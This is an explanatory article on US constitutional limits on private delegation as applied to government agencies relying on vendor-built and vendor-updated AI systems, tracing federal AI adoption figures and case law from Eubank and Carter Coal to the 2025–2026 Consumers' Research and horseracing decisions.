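# Constitutional limits on handing governmental decisions to privately controlled AI

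## What does it mean to hand a governmental decision to privately controlled AI?

Governments make a very large number of decisions about individual people and companies, such as who receives a benefit and how much, who pays a penalty, and which company wins a contract. Agencies increasingly make these decisions with artificial intelligence (AI), software that has learned from data how to predict, classify or write. Often a private company built the software, runs it on its own computers and revises it while the agency is using it. Private delegation is the legal term for giving a person or body outside government a share in exercising public power, and American courts have policed it since at least the 1930s.

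A government agency may give away a good deal of power when it buys a system to calculate people's benefits. How much depends on how far the system's output determines the outcome and on who controls the things that produce that output. Buying a word processor delegates no power, because how the program works doesn't affect anyone's benefits.

### How much AI the US government uses, and who supplies it

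US federal agencies must report their uses of AI every year. The 2025 inventory lists more than 3,600, which is 69% more than in 2024 and five times the number in 2023, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Some of the rise comes from fuller reporting. NASA's count went from 18 to 425 after it began to include research projects, but the rest of the government still added about 1,000 uses, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

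The total is a rough guide to AI in operation because it includes planned, trial and retired uses and leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, which are heavy users. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the number of uses that agencies had deployed or piloted at 1,818. Agencies labelled 445 of the listed uses "high-impact", a category for systems that affect people's rights, safety or benefits. At the Social Security Administration, which pays old-age and disability benefits, 17 uses, about half of its list, support services to the public and benefits processing.

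Growth has been fastest in generative AI, which writes text or makes images. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a study by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found 32 such uses at 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 a year later.

Private companies supply much of the AI that agencies use, but the records are patchy. *AI in Action*, the government's summary of the 2024 inventory, reported that agencies had developed about half of the listed systems in-house. Most entries in the 2025 inventory give no details of development. Among the roughly 1,600 that do, Brookings found that contractors had built 63%, alone or together with agency staff, and 72% of those in full use. The two years' figures cover different sets of entries, so they do not prove a shift towards outside suppliers. The 72% figure matters more to a person with a claim before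 an agency, though, because it covers the systems that agencies have put into full use.

Agencies are even vaguer about who the suppliers are. They filled in the vendor field for only 115 of the 445 high-impact systems, according to AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, and some of those entries read "Not available" or "AI Service Provider". The Social Security Administration, by contrast, lists IBM as the vendor of its Quick Disability Determinations model, and Microsoft and OpenAI as the vendors of a tool for vocational assessments in disability cases. Across the whole inventory, GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counted 102 uses that run on a version of Microsoft's Copilot.

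Spending has grown along with use. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) counts 1,743 federal AI contracts in 2026, up from 961 in 2024, with $7.2 billion obligated. Most of that money is for defence, so the total is weak evidence about AI in decisions on benefits or penalties. None of these figures covers the states, which run a large part of the American welfare system.

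### An example: home care

A hypothetical state agency pays for 24,000 disabled people to have help at home with washing, dressing, cooking and getting about. It reassesses each person once a year, or 2,000 files a month. For each file, an AI system proposes a number of weekly hours of care. A caseworker sees the proposal and can change it. The caseworker therefore has an override right, which is the legal power to depart from what an AI system recommends or decides in a particular case.

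The vendor that supplies the system hosts it on its own servers and can change how it behaves while the agency is using it, which makes it a vendor-updated system. The agency is invented, but Arkansas did give this task to an algorithm in the 2010s, as The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* recounts.

Small changes can have large effects in a programme of this size. Suppose that a revision lowered the average proposal by one hour a week, and that caseworkers accepted every proposal. After a year the agency would be paying for 24,000 fewer hours of care each week, though no legislator, agency head or caseworker would have chosen to cut anything.

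### What a vendor may control

An AI system has several layers, and a vendor may control some or all of them. Most of these layers appear in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies run. The memo is about political bias in large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, but its list of what agencies may ask vendors to disclose also shows where a vendor can shape an answer.

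The central component is the trained model, a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model turns an input (here, an assessment file) into a useful output (a number of hours). Nobody can read a rule off the weights the way a caseworker reads one in a manual. Brookings observes that an administrator can trace the logic step by step when an ordinary database gives an odd result, whereas the reasoning behind an AI system's suggestion to deny a benefit may be hard to explain or even to reproduce. OMB advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, terms that would force a vendor to disclose its weights. The Regulatory Review points out that commercial licences often also leave the model's design and training data under the vendor's control.

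GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 federal purchases of AI and found that most were contracts for services, in which the vendor supplies capabilities and outputs on a continuing basis. Under such a contract, the home-care agency sends a file to the vendor and gets a number back. If the vendor closes the service, the agency may have no copy of the model to fall back on.

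A system that uses a large language model also has default instructions, usually called a system prompt. This is plain-language text that accompanies every request and tells the model how to respond. OMB notes that it can govern what the model does when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Information in care files is often like this. A one-sentence instruction to propose the lower figure in doubtful cases would have a very different effect from a one-sentence instruction to refer them to a caseworker. Some products let the customer add instructions, but these do not replace the vendor's.

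Filters are separate checks that block or alter what goes into the model or comes out of it. Vendors install them for good reasons, such as stopping a chatbot from producing violent or sexual material. In a care file, the same filter might block a nurse's notes on wounds or abuse, and the model would then propose care hours without the most serious part of the record.

The vendor's usage terms set out what customers may do with the system, and they can matter even to the most powerful customer. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* reports that early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let its tools be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the defence secretary responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. The administration then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's software, which GovExec had found in 25 listed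 uses, most of them at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. Those agencies stood to lose a tool because of a dispute over uses unrelated to their own work.

Updates can alter every layer described so far. Commercial developers are "continually updating" what their systems can do, in GAO's words, and the changes may do more than improve what the agency ordered. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the rest of the government, acquired a program for tracking building maintenance that came with a chatbot GSA had not specified but the vendor had offered as an extra. OMB says only that agencies should consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds new AI features to a product under contract. Federal purchasing terms are also changing. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that a GSA contract clause on AI is due to become mandatory on 19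 October 2026.

Several companies may share these layers. Agencies often get a model through a reseller or as part of a larger product, and the reseller may add its own filters and instructions. The agency then depends on the original developer's willingness to cooperate through the middleman. For example, Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses a face-recognition app whose vendor is the Japanese company NEC. According to the agency's inventory entry, which AI Analytics reproduces, it gets NEC's technology through another agency and has no direct contract with NEC.

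Control is therefore a matter of degree. A home-care agency that ran an openly licensed model on its own machines would control nearly every layer. An agency that subscribed to a finished service might control none of them, and could rely only on its contract and its caseworkers' power to disagree.

### Informing, recommending and deciding

The other half of the matter is what the output does once it arrives. An AI system can play one of three roles in an official decision:

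- It informs an official. The system summarises the medical records and picks out changes since last year, and the caseworker works out the hours.
- It recommends an outcome that stands unless someone changes it. The system proposes 22 hours a week, and 22 hours is what the person gets if the caseworker does nothing to the figure.
- It decides. The award goes out without any official acting on the file, and a person who objects must appeal.

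The home-care system recommends figures, which is the hardest role to classify because its practical effect depends on how caseworkers respond. The system is close to an adviser if they study each file and often depart from its proposal. But if they accept every figure, the results are the same as if the system decided, even though the software and the legal rules have not changed.

Under President Biden, federal agencies had to flag AI systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes touching rights or safety. In 2025 the Trump administration replaced that wording with a test of whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision with legal or other significant effects. A system that makes the decision itself meets either test. A system that only recommends a decision would surely have met the Biden test, but under the new one an agency can argue that the principal basis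 for the decision is a caseworker's judgment.

Agencies have made that argument. Brookings traced 32 uses that lost their higher-risk label between the two inventories, and for more than half of them the stated reason was that the AI did not form the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, told FedScoop that where the line falls "can be really hard to tell" when a system feeds into a human process, and that it is much easier to establish whether AI is part of the process at all. Friedler has a stake in the older wording, but the objection is sound because the newer test depends on how much weight an official gave to the AI's output, which few agencies can observe.

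### The constitutional ideas involved

To delegate is to let someone else exercise a power that the law has given to you. Legislatures often do this by passing a statute in general terms and leaving an agency to work out the details. Delegation becomes a constitutional matter when the holder of a power may not give it away, or may do so only on certain conditions.

Separation of powers is one source of such conditions. Under the US Constitution, Congress makes federal laws, the president carries them out, and the courts judge disputes under them. Judges have inferred from this division that no branch may simply transfer its power to another branch or to someone outside government.

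Due process is another constitutional limit. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from depriving a person of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", and the Fourteenth Amendment applies the same rule to the states. At a minimum, due process requires fair procedure, such as notice of a decision and a chance to contest it before someone impartial. It can also protect benefits that a statute entitles people to receive.

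The public nondelegation doctrine requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its choices. *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, explains that courts have applied this rule leniently, accepting even an instruction to set "fair and equitable" prices. The private nondelegation doctrine allows a private party to take part in exercising federal power only if it is subordinate to a public body with authority to watch, reject and change its work. A carefully drafted statute can satisfy the public doctrine and still leave a problem under the private one. For example, even if Congress defined the need for care in full detail, a court would still have to determine whether anyone in government was supervising the company that applied the definition.

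The private nondelegation doctrine restrains federal power, so it does not apply directly to the home-care agency, which belongs to a state. People who lose care hours could invoke the Fourteenth Amendment's due process guarantee and any limits on delegation in their state's constitution. The doctrine would apply directly to a federal agency that used the same system to award disability benefits.

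Suppose the home-care agency tested and approved the system, and the vendor has since changed the model, its instructions or its filters. Caseworkers still have the legal power to alter any of the month's 2,000 proposals. The constitutional question is whether that power makes the resulting awards the state's own decisions, or whether the state has handed part of its authority to a company it does not adequately control.

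## Why may a government not give its power to private hands?

No clause of the US Constitution mentions delegating government power to private parties. Judges developed the limit case by case, and they still disagree about which part of the Constitution it comes from. The disagreement matters in practice because each possible source forbids something different, and some bind only the federal government.

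The usual justification is accountability. Larkin (2019) argues in *Regrounding the Private Delegation Doctrine* that the Constitution gives power to three branches whose members answer to the public because voters elect them or another official appoints them. The public then knows whom to blame when the government interferes with someone's life, liberty or property. This is Larkin's reply to the view that a law may harmlessly return some governmental power to private persons because all such power comes from the people. A private company's managers are not chosen this way, and they may decide in their own interest. If a vendor's update lowered home-care awards, voters would find it hard to know which official to blame.

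### Neighbours who controlled each other's land

The earliest of the leading cases concerned a bay window in Richmond, Virginia. A city ordinance allowed the owners of two-thirds of the property along a block to ask a city committee for a building line, which no new house could cross. Eubank had a permit for a brick house and had assembled the materials when his neighbours petitioned for a line in January 1909. The committee drew it about 14 feet from the street. Eubank's planned window crossed the line by about three feet, and a local court fined him $25.

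In *Eubank v. City of Richmond* (1912), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let the owners of two-thirds of the property on a block require a city committee to set a line that new buildings could not cross. The committee chose where the line went, between 5 and 30 feet from the street, but it could not refuse to set one. The ordinance gave the neighbours no standard to follow, so they could act "solely for their own interest or even capriciously". The justices judged the ordinance by what it allowed, whatever these particular neighbours had done, and it would have allowed one person who owned two-thirds of a block to impose a line on everyone else there.

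In 1927 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld another city's building line. The city council had kept the power to make exceptions in cases of hardship. The Court refused to presume that the council would use this power unfairly, although it had not given Eubank's neighbours the same benefit of the doubt.

A year later the Court considered a Seattle ordinance that let neighbours forbid a building altogether. The trustee of a home for elderly poor people wanted to replace it with a larger one, but needed written consent from the owners of two-thirds of the property within 400 feet. In *Seattle Trust v. Roberge* (1928), the Court struck down the requirement because the neighbours could refuse for selfish or arbitrary reasons and no official could review their refusal. Richmond and Seattle both lost under the Fourteenth Amendment's due process guarantee, and neither case concerned the division of power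 among the federal branches.

### From poultry to coal

The federal cases came out of the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Depression. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let trade groups draft codes of fair competition for their industries. The owners of a Brooklyn slaughterhouse challenged the Act after they were convicted of breaking the live poultry code. The Supreme Court struck it down in *Schechter Poultry* (1935) and wrote that giving legislative power to trade associations was "unknown to our law".

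That phrase did not decide the case, though lawyers often quote it as the origin of the private rule. Volokh (2023) points out in *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine* that a trade group could only propose a code. The president could approve it with changes, reject it or write a different one. The Court objected instead that Congress had given the president too little guidance, which is a defect under the public nondelegation doctrine.

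The next case did involve private power to make binding rules. The Bituminous Coal Conservation Act of 1935 set up a federal commission and 23 coal districts, each with its own board. The Act taxed producers 15% of their coal sales but refunded almost all of the tax to those that joined its scheme. If producers of more than two-thirds of the coal agreed on wages and hours with representatives of more than half of the miners, the other producers in the scheme had to follow the agreement. The directors of the Carter Coal Company thought the Act unconstitutional but decided to join because they feared the tax might bankrupt the company. Carter, a shareholder, sued to stop them.

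In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court held that Congress had no power over wages in mining and that the wage clause also violated due process. Justice Sutherland wrote that producing coal is a private activity but regulating its production is a governmental function, and that nobody may be given such power over another person's business, "and especially of a competitor". The Court also struck down the price rules, because the majority thought Congress would not have passed them without the wage clause. It did not decide whether the price rules would have been valid on their own.

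Government lawyers had argued that Congress made the law and that the private agreement was only an event that triggered it, as events often trigger statutes. Chief Justice Hughes rejected the argument in a separate opinion because it would let Congress treat anyone's orders as "events" and give them the force of law, which would remove every limit on delegation. The same objection would apply to a statute that awarded each disabled person whatever number of hours a company's program produced.

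Hughes did accept a narrower use of private consent in *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), where the Court upheld a federal law that let the secretary of agriculture set standards for tobacco and designate markets where nobody could sell it without inspection. A designation took effect only if two-thirds of the growers in that market voted for it. The growers could decide whether a federal rule took effect but could not write it, whereas the coal producers had been able to set the wages and hours their competitors had to accept.

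Congress had meanwhile passed a second coal law. It created a commission of seven to set minimum prices, and Time reported that Carter Coal was preparing to challenge that one too. The case that reached the Court came from an Arkansas mining company that had refused to join, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). The main changes were these:

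| | 1935 Act | 1937 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum prices | District boards established them, in the majority's description | District boards proposed them, and the commission approved, rejected or modified them |
| Wages and hours | A private agreement could bind other producers | No such clause |
| Pressure to join | 15% tax on sales, mostly refunded to members | 19.5% tax on sales by non-members |
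| Result | Struck down in 1936 | Upheld in 1940 |

The pressure to join was at least as strong under the second law, so it cannot explain the different result. Justice Douglas explained that the industry boards "function subordinately to the Commission", which oversaw them, had authority over them, and set the prices itself. This is an early example of approval before effect, in which a public body must approve the private party's output before it binds anyone.

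The two cases are less comparable than they may seem. The second law did not contain the wage and hour provision the Court struck down in 1936. The price rules it upheld in 1940 corresponded to a part of the first law that it had never ruled on. By 1940, the justices had also adopted a much broader view of Congress's power over commerce. *Sunshine Anthracite* therefore establishes that subordination of this kind is enough, but it gives little guidance on how much less subordination a court would accept.

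### Who counts as private

These limits on private power apply only if the recipient is private, and Congress cannot settle whether it is private by labelling it. The leading cases are about Amtrak, the national passenger railway, which Congress declared by statute not to be a government agency. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), an artist sued after Amtrak refused to show a political billboard in a New York station. The Court held that Amtrak was part of the government for free speech purposes. According to the Congressional Research Service, it did so because Congress had created Amtrak by statute, had done so to advance governmental objectives, and had kept for the government permanent authority to appoint a majority of the directors.

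The second dispute was about delegation itself. A 2008 law gave Amtrak a share in writing performance standards for passenger trains, and the freight railways whose tracks those trains use objected. In 2013 a federal appeals court in Washington held that Amtrak was private and that no amount of guidance from Congress could make the law constitutional. The Supreme Court overturned that decision in *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015) because it considered Amtrak governmental for this purpose too. It relied on a wider set of facts, including the political branches' control over Amtrak's mission, many of its daily operations and, in practice, its annual budget. According to CRS, some courts have since looked beyond the three elements in *Lebron*.

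An ordinary AI vendor is private under either approach. Its founders set it up as a business, its shareholders choose the directors, and no branch of government sets its budget. Even a company that earned most of its money from federal contracts would not count as part of the government under the *Lebron* test. A corporation that Congress created to run AI models for agencies, with a board appointed by the president, probably would. A court would then ask only whether Congress had given it an intelligible principle to follow.

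A company can be private in this sense and still have to respect constitutional rights. Those rights generally bind only "state actors", usually government bodies, but Volokh notes that the term also covers some companies that perform traditional public functions, such as running prisons. A court could therefore treat the same vendor as private in a delegation claim and as a state actor in a due process claim.

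### Where the rule might come from

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress all federal legislative power. If the rule comes from Article I, it limits how much lawmaking Congress may give away, and Congress can fix a violation by giving clearer instructions. Some judges believe that Article I also forbids any transfer of lawmaking to private parties, however clear the instructions. In a dispute over whether federal health-care rules could depend on standards set by a private actuaries' board, Judge Ho of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, argued that the Constitution does not allow legislative power to pass to others, "especially not to private parties".

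Article II gives the executive power to the president. In *An Executive-Power Non-Delegation Doctrine for the Private Administration of Federal Law*, Mishra develops a limit on private delegation from this clause. Mishra asks whether the task involves executive power, meaning the power to see that the laws are carried out, and, if it does, whether the private party is a proper subordinate of the president. Weak presidential control of one kind could be acceptable if control of another kind was strong, provided that the president remained accountable for the result. This limit would also cover delegations that the president or an agency makes without instruction from Congress.

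The Appointments Clause, also in Article II, covers officers of the United States, who are people who hold a continuing position and exercise "significant authority" under federal law. The president must nominate them and the Senate must confirm them, though Congress may let the president alone, the courts or department heads appoint lesser officers. The clause does not cover occasional work. In *United States v. Germaine* (1879), the Court held that a surgeon who examined pensioners for the government was not an officer, partly because the government called on him only when a case arose.

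Contractors who do a government's work every day are harder to classify. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in 2007 that being a contractor does not in itself exempt anyone from the Appointments Clause. Most contractors fall outside the clause because their work has no legal effect on others until the government adopts it. If a company did hold binding power, the individuals exercising it would need their own appointments. Appointing the company would not be enough because, as Volokh explains, shareholders can replace its managers and staff at any time, which would let private owners choose federal officers.

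Due process forbids the government to put a person's liberty or property under the control of a private party that has a stake in the outcome, as Carter Coal's competitors did. Under *Eubank* and *Roberge*, the concern also covers private parties who may act on taste or whim. Unlike the other sources, due process can support a claim for money. But it helps only people who have a protected interest to lose, which may exclude applicants for a discretionary grant.

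### Is there a separate private doctrine at all?

Volokh argues that these general limits are the only ones and that none of them singles out private parties. One of the strongest cases for this view is *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway Co. v. Taylor* (1908), in which a private railway association chose the standard height of the drawbars that connect freight cars, and a federal commission then had to adopt it. The Court rejected the delegation complaint in one paragraph, comparing the arrangement with a law that gave the treasury secretary authority over tea inspection. In *Currin*, it likewise compared the tobacco growers' vote with a power Congress had given the president. Volokh reads *Carter Coal* as a due process decision about self-interested competitors and notes that the Court cited *Eubank* and *Roberge* in support.

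Larkin tries to reconcile the cases by saying that the growers in *Currin* could only prevent regulation. Volokh replies that this does not explain the railway case, where the association chose the content of the rule. That seems right, and the railway case is a problem for the view that an agency must always be able to reject a private party's work.

The later history of the Amtrak case supports Volokh on a different point, because treating Amtrak as public did not save the law. When the case returned to the appeals court, the same judge who had called Amtrak private accepted that it was public, but struck down the law again in 2016, this time because Amtrak had a financial interest in the standards.

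*Sunshine Anthracite*, which is not among the four Supreme Court decisions that Volokh cites as upholding private delegations, is harder to fit into Volokh's account. The 1937 Act contained detailed standards for coal prices, which should have been enough if private status made no difference. But the Court also asked whether Congress had given power to the industry, and concluded that it had not, because the commission had the final say. Volokh could respond that boards that only make proposals have received no power, so the case leaves open what would happen if they had.

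Justices Alito and Thomas wrote in separate opinions in the 2015 Amtrak case that private parties may never exercise federal regulatory power, because they belong to none of the three branches. Volokh thinks their position differs from his mostly in wording, since a proper appointment would satisfy both. The Court has not adopted their view. But in 2025, after Volokh's article appeared, a majority asked whether a private company was subordinate to the agency it served, and lower courts now apply that test to a private horseracing regulator.

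Volokh's thesis therefore no longer describes what federal courts do, because they ask a question about private parties that they do not ask about agencies. Sorting the possible defects is still useful because it helps identify the remedy. If an agency depends too heavily on a vendor and the problem is that no official can reject the vendor's output, a more detailed statute would help little.

### Which source matters most for a company's AI system

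Due process is the most important limit on a state agency such as the one that runs the home-care programme, since Articles I and II do not apply to it. Disabled people who already receive care have a protected interest in keeping it, and the agency that awards the hours is plainly a state actor even if its vendor is not.

The closest precedent for claimants is *Eubank*, where neighbours decided how much of a lot its owner could use. No standard governed their decision, and the city could not refuse it. At the home-care agency, caseworkers can change any figure. The vendor also differs from the neighbours in *Eubank*, who wanted something for themselves. A claimant would therefore have to show that the vendor has a comparable interest, or that nobody can state the standard the system used to set the hours. The second argument has some force where the standard lies in a model's weights.

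For a federal agency, Article II is a better basis for a challenge than Article I. An Article I challenge is weak because courts accept very general instructions from Congress, and benefit statutes are often far more detailed than that. Applying such a statute to one person's file is carrying out the law, which is executive work. The agency that buys a vendor's system also usually makes the decision to use it, and Mishra's version of the limit is designed to cover such delegations. Under it, an agency that could not read a model's weights might make up for this by controlling when the model changes and checking its results.

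Article II is also relevant to updates. Volokh discusses dynamic incorporation, in which a law adopts an outside body's standard, including any future changes to it. For example, eligibility for federal disability benefits might depend on whatever the American Medical Association currently counts as an impairment. Volokh leans towards the view that anyone who can single-handedly change another person's rights under federal law must be accountable to the federal government, and suggests using the Appointments Clause to ensure this. A vendor whose update automatically changed federal disability awards would have a similar power, and would use it far more regularly than the surgeon in *Germaine* examined pensioners.

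An agency would probably rely on the principle that a contractor's work binds nobody until an official adopts it, rather than ask the Senate to confirm a vendor's engineers. That defence is weak if officials accept every figure without reading it, unless the legal power to refuse is enough by itself.

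## How much supervision have courts required?

An agency's legal power to reject a private company's work can be enough supervision by itself. The Supreme Court reached that conclusion in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which allows a private company to calculate figures for an agency as long as they have no effect until the agency approves them. The Court did not object to how readily the agency approved them. Later disputes have mostly been about what an agency must be free to reject, and how early it must be able to do so.

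### Figures that take effect only with approval

Telecommunications carriers pay every quarter into the Universal Service Fund, which makes phone and internet services affordable for people who might otherwise go without. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, sets what they owe as a percentage of their revenue. A private nonprofit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, runs the fund and estimates what it will spend and what the carriers will earn. The percentage is roughly projected spending divided by projected revenue. If the company projected $2 billion of spending and $8 billion of revenue, carriers would owe 25%. Another $80 million of projected spending would raise that to 26%.

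The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three and described the company's work as non-binding advice, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*. The challengers had accused the FCC of rubber-stamping, or approving the company's figures without examining them. The FCC's rules do make approval easy, because the figures count as approved if the agency takes no action within 14 days of publishing them. According to CRS, the majority replied that it is enough that the figures need the agency's approval to take effect, "regardless of how freely given" that approval is.

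The FCC's habit of agreeing with the company did not trouble the Court, which was asking who held the power to decide. The FCC kept that power however often it agreed. The Court also had other reasons to think the FCC was in charge, which Judge Duncan (2026) lists in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*: the FCC appointed the company's board and approved its budget, the company had to follow FCC directives, the FCC could review its work from scratch, and the company made no policy but was "just doing arithmetic".

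An AI system that proposes care hours has to give some weight to a person's poor balance or failing memory, and the statute may not specify how much. The coal decision of 1940 makes it hard for a claimant to object that *Consumers' Research* covers only mechanical work. The industry boards in the coal case proposed prices, which is plainly a matter of policy, and the Court still found them subordinate. The absence of policymaking probably helped the FCC in *Consumers' Research* without being essential.

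The Court also rejected the Fifth Circuit's view that two delegations can be unconstitutional in combination even if each is lawful alone. The Fifth Circuit had struck the scheme down because Congress gave the FCC loose guidance and the FCC then relied on a private company. The majority answered that the doctrines on public and private delegation "do not operate on the same axis". People challenging an AI system therefore gain little by pointing to a vague statute if the agency has sufficient control over its vendor.

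### Approval without the power to disagree

A court held the first version of the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 unconstitutional even though a federal agency had to approve each rule before it took effect. Under the Act, a private nonprofit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, writes national rules on doping, medication and racetrack safety. It sends each proposed rule to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection and competition agency, which publishes it for comment and has 60 days to decide whether to approve it. Under that first version, the FTC had to approve any rule that was "consistent" with the Act and with the rules it had already approved.

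Associations of racehorse owners and trainers sued, and in 2022 the Fifth Circuit held that this arrangement made the FTC subordinate to the Authority. The FTC could review whether a rule was lawful but not whether it was good policy. When people objected to the Authority's rule on horseshoes, for example, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's view.

Congress quickly amended the Act to let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. It took the wording from the law under which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates stockbrokers. In January 2023 the FTC announced that it could now make its own policy choices. The Sixth Circuit accepted the amended rulemaking system that year, and the Fifth Circuit did so in 2024 and again on 11 June 2026.

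The horsemen argued that the FTC's power to change rules came too late in the process. The FTC may modify only rules that the Authority has already issued, so people might have to obey a rule while the FTC was still changing it. Duncan, writing for the Fifth Circuit in 2026, answered that the FTC could postpone a rule's starting date, and that anyone who did have to obey a rule in the meantime could sue then. Texas added that the FTC, unlike the FCC, neither appoints the private body's board nor approves its budget. Duncan thought these differences mattered much less than the FTC's final say over the content of every rule.

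That ruling is generous to the government, since the FTC still cannot reject a proposal simply because it dislikes the policy. It must first write its own rule, and the Authority's proposals must then be consistent with it. The Fifth Circuit treated these two steps together as enough control, which suggests that an agency could supervise an AI vendor partly by setting binding standards in advance. The agency would still need the power to change those standards whenever it disagreed with the results.

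A caseworker at the home-care agency who could correct a proposed figure only if it broke a regulation would be in the FTC's original position. Most disputes about care hours are about judgment. If 18 and 22 hours were both lawful for the same person, the caseworker would have to accept whichever number the system produced.

### Enforcement that begins without approval

The Authority can also enforce its rules by demanding records, searching stables, imposing fines and bans, and asking a federal court to order violators to stop. For doping cases it must use another private body, which currently operates as the Horseracing Integrity and Welfare Unit. A person who is penalized can appeal to an administrative law judge, an official who hears disputes inside an agency, and then ask the FTC to review the judge's decision. Both the judge and the FTC can consider the case from scratch.

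In this kind of review, the public body can undo the private party's decision only after it binds someone. An appeal does not automatically suspend a penalty, but the administrative law judge or the FTC may suspend it.

In the June 2026 decision, the Fifth Circuit struck down the enforcement provisions for violating the private nondelegation doctrine. Duncan reasoned that investigating, searching, penalising and suing are executive functions, and that the Authority could do all of them without asking the FTC. He compared the system to a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop drivers and issue speeding tickets. Most people would say that the enthusiasts were enforcing the speed limit, even if the police department reviewed the fines later.

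Cases support the comparison. The Authority's investigators searched a trailer where a veterinarian had left two buckets of a newly banned substance, and the Authority imposed a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban. An administrative law judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it. In another case, investigators questioned a woman and searched her barn and her mother's car. The Authority fined her $55,000 and banned her from racing for 48 months. She then settled, so the FTC never ruled on the penalty. By June 2026, the Authority's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings.

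The Supreme Court had told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider an earlier version of this decision in light of *Consumers' Research*. Duncan concluded that the new case changed nothing, because it applied the same test of subordination to a very different private party. The telecommunications company's figures had no "legal (or, indeed, practical) effect" until the FCC approved them, so the FCC could review them from scratch before anybody owed money. The FTC, by contrast, hears an appeal only after a search or an interrogation has already happened.

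Duncan also compared the FTC with the SEC. The SEC can investigate and sue stockbrokers itself, remove members of FINRA's board for cause, and end FINRA's regulatory role altogether. Duncan read the Act as giving the FTC no equivalent powers over the Authority. On this reasoning, the ability to take the work back is a form of supervision, so an agency that kept enough trained staff to assess care needs without its AI vendor would have a better case than one that had dismissed them.

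### Why the appeals courts disagree

The Sixth Circuit upheld the same enforcement provisions on 17 December 2025. CRS explains that the court considered the Authority subordinate because an administrative law judge, and possibly the FTC, could review its sanctions. The court added that the FTC could write rules to restrict investigations, or even to require the Authority to ask permission before any enforcement action.

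The Eighth Circuit had taken a similar position in 2024, when a divided panel refused to block the Act. The Supreme Court set that judgment aside on 30 June 2025 and told the Eighth Circuit to reconsider it, according to SCOTUSblog's *Walmsley v. Federal Trade Commission*. The Eighth Circuit had not issued a new decision when the Fifth Circuit ruled a year later, so its 2024 opinion shows how those judges reasoned but has little force as precedent.

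Part of the disagreement arises because the plaintiffs brought a facial challenge, which is a claim that a law is invalid in all its applications. A single lawful application is enough to defeat such a claim. The Sixth Circuit thought an ordinary penalty that government officials can review was a lawful application. Chief Judge Sutton, who wrote that court's 2023 opinion, had also reasoned that the FTC could make rules to bring all of the Authority's enforcement under its control. Whether the FTC had yet done so did not matter in a facial challenge.

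Duncan rejected this argument because the Act assigns enforcement to the Authority, and an agency cannot use its rulemaking power to rewrite a statute. The FTC could, for example, require the Authority to have good cause before searching, but the Authority would still decide whether to search. The horsemen objected to the Authority having that power, and it would keep the power whatever rules the FTC wrote.

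The Fifth Circuit's argument is strongest for investigations and lawsuits. The Authority can conduct a search without the FTC's prior approval, and the Act gives the FTC no role when the Authority asks a court for an order. The argument is weaker for fines, because a stay could keep a fine from taking effect until officials had reviewed it. That might count as the one lawful application the Sixth Circuit needed. The federal government also argues that the Fifth Circuit misunderstood how much power the Act gives the FTC. If the government is right, the FTC could require approval in advance, and the Fifth Circuit's main reason for allowing a facial challenge would no longer hold.

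A challenge to a government AI system would often look different, because agencies usually obtain these systems by contract, and a contract does not limit an agency's powers the way a statute does. The agency could decide at any time to require a caseworker's approval before each award goes out. A claimant would therefore do better to challenge a particular decision than the whole arrangement. In such a case, the agency's power to supervise the vendor would be a poor defence if it had not yet arranged to use it.

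### Petitions to the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court had intervened twice before these rulings, without deciding whether the enforcement provisions are constitutional. In October 2024 it suspended the Fifth Circuit's first decision against the provisions, according to SCOTUSblog's *Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority v. National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association*. In June 2025 it sent the cases back to all three appeals courts.

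The losing parties on both sides of the split then asked the Supreme Court for review. Oklahoma petitioned against the Sixth Circuit's decision on 15 May 2026, according to the Court's docket for *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026), and the federal government petitioned against the Fifth Circuit's decision in August. Both petitions were still pending on 8 September. Around that time the Supreme Court Report, a website that forecasts which cases the Court will take, estimated a 62% chance that it would take the government's case, compared with an average of 4.1% for petitions of that type. This is only a statistical estimate, but the Court often takes cases when appeals courts disagree about whether a federal law is valid.

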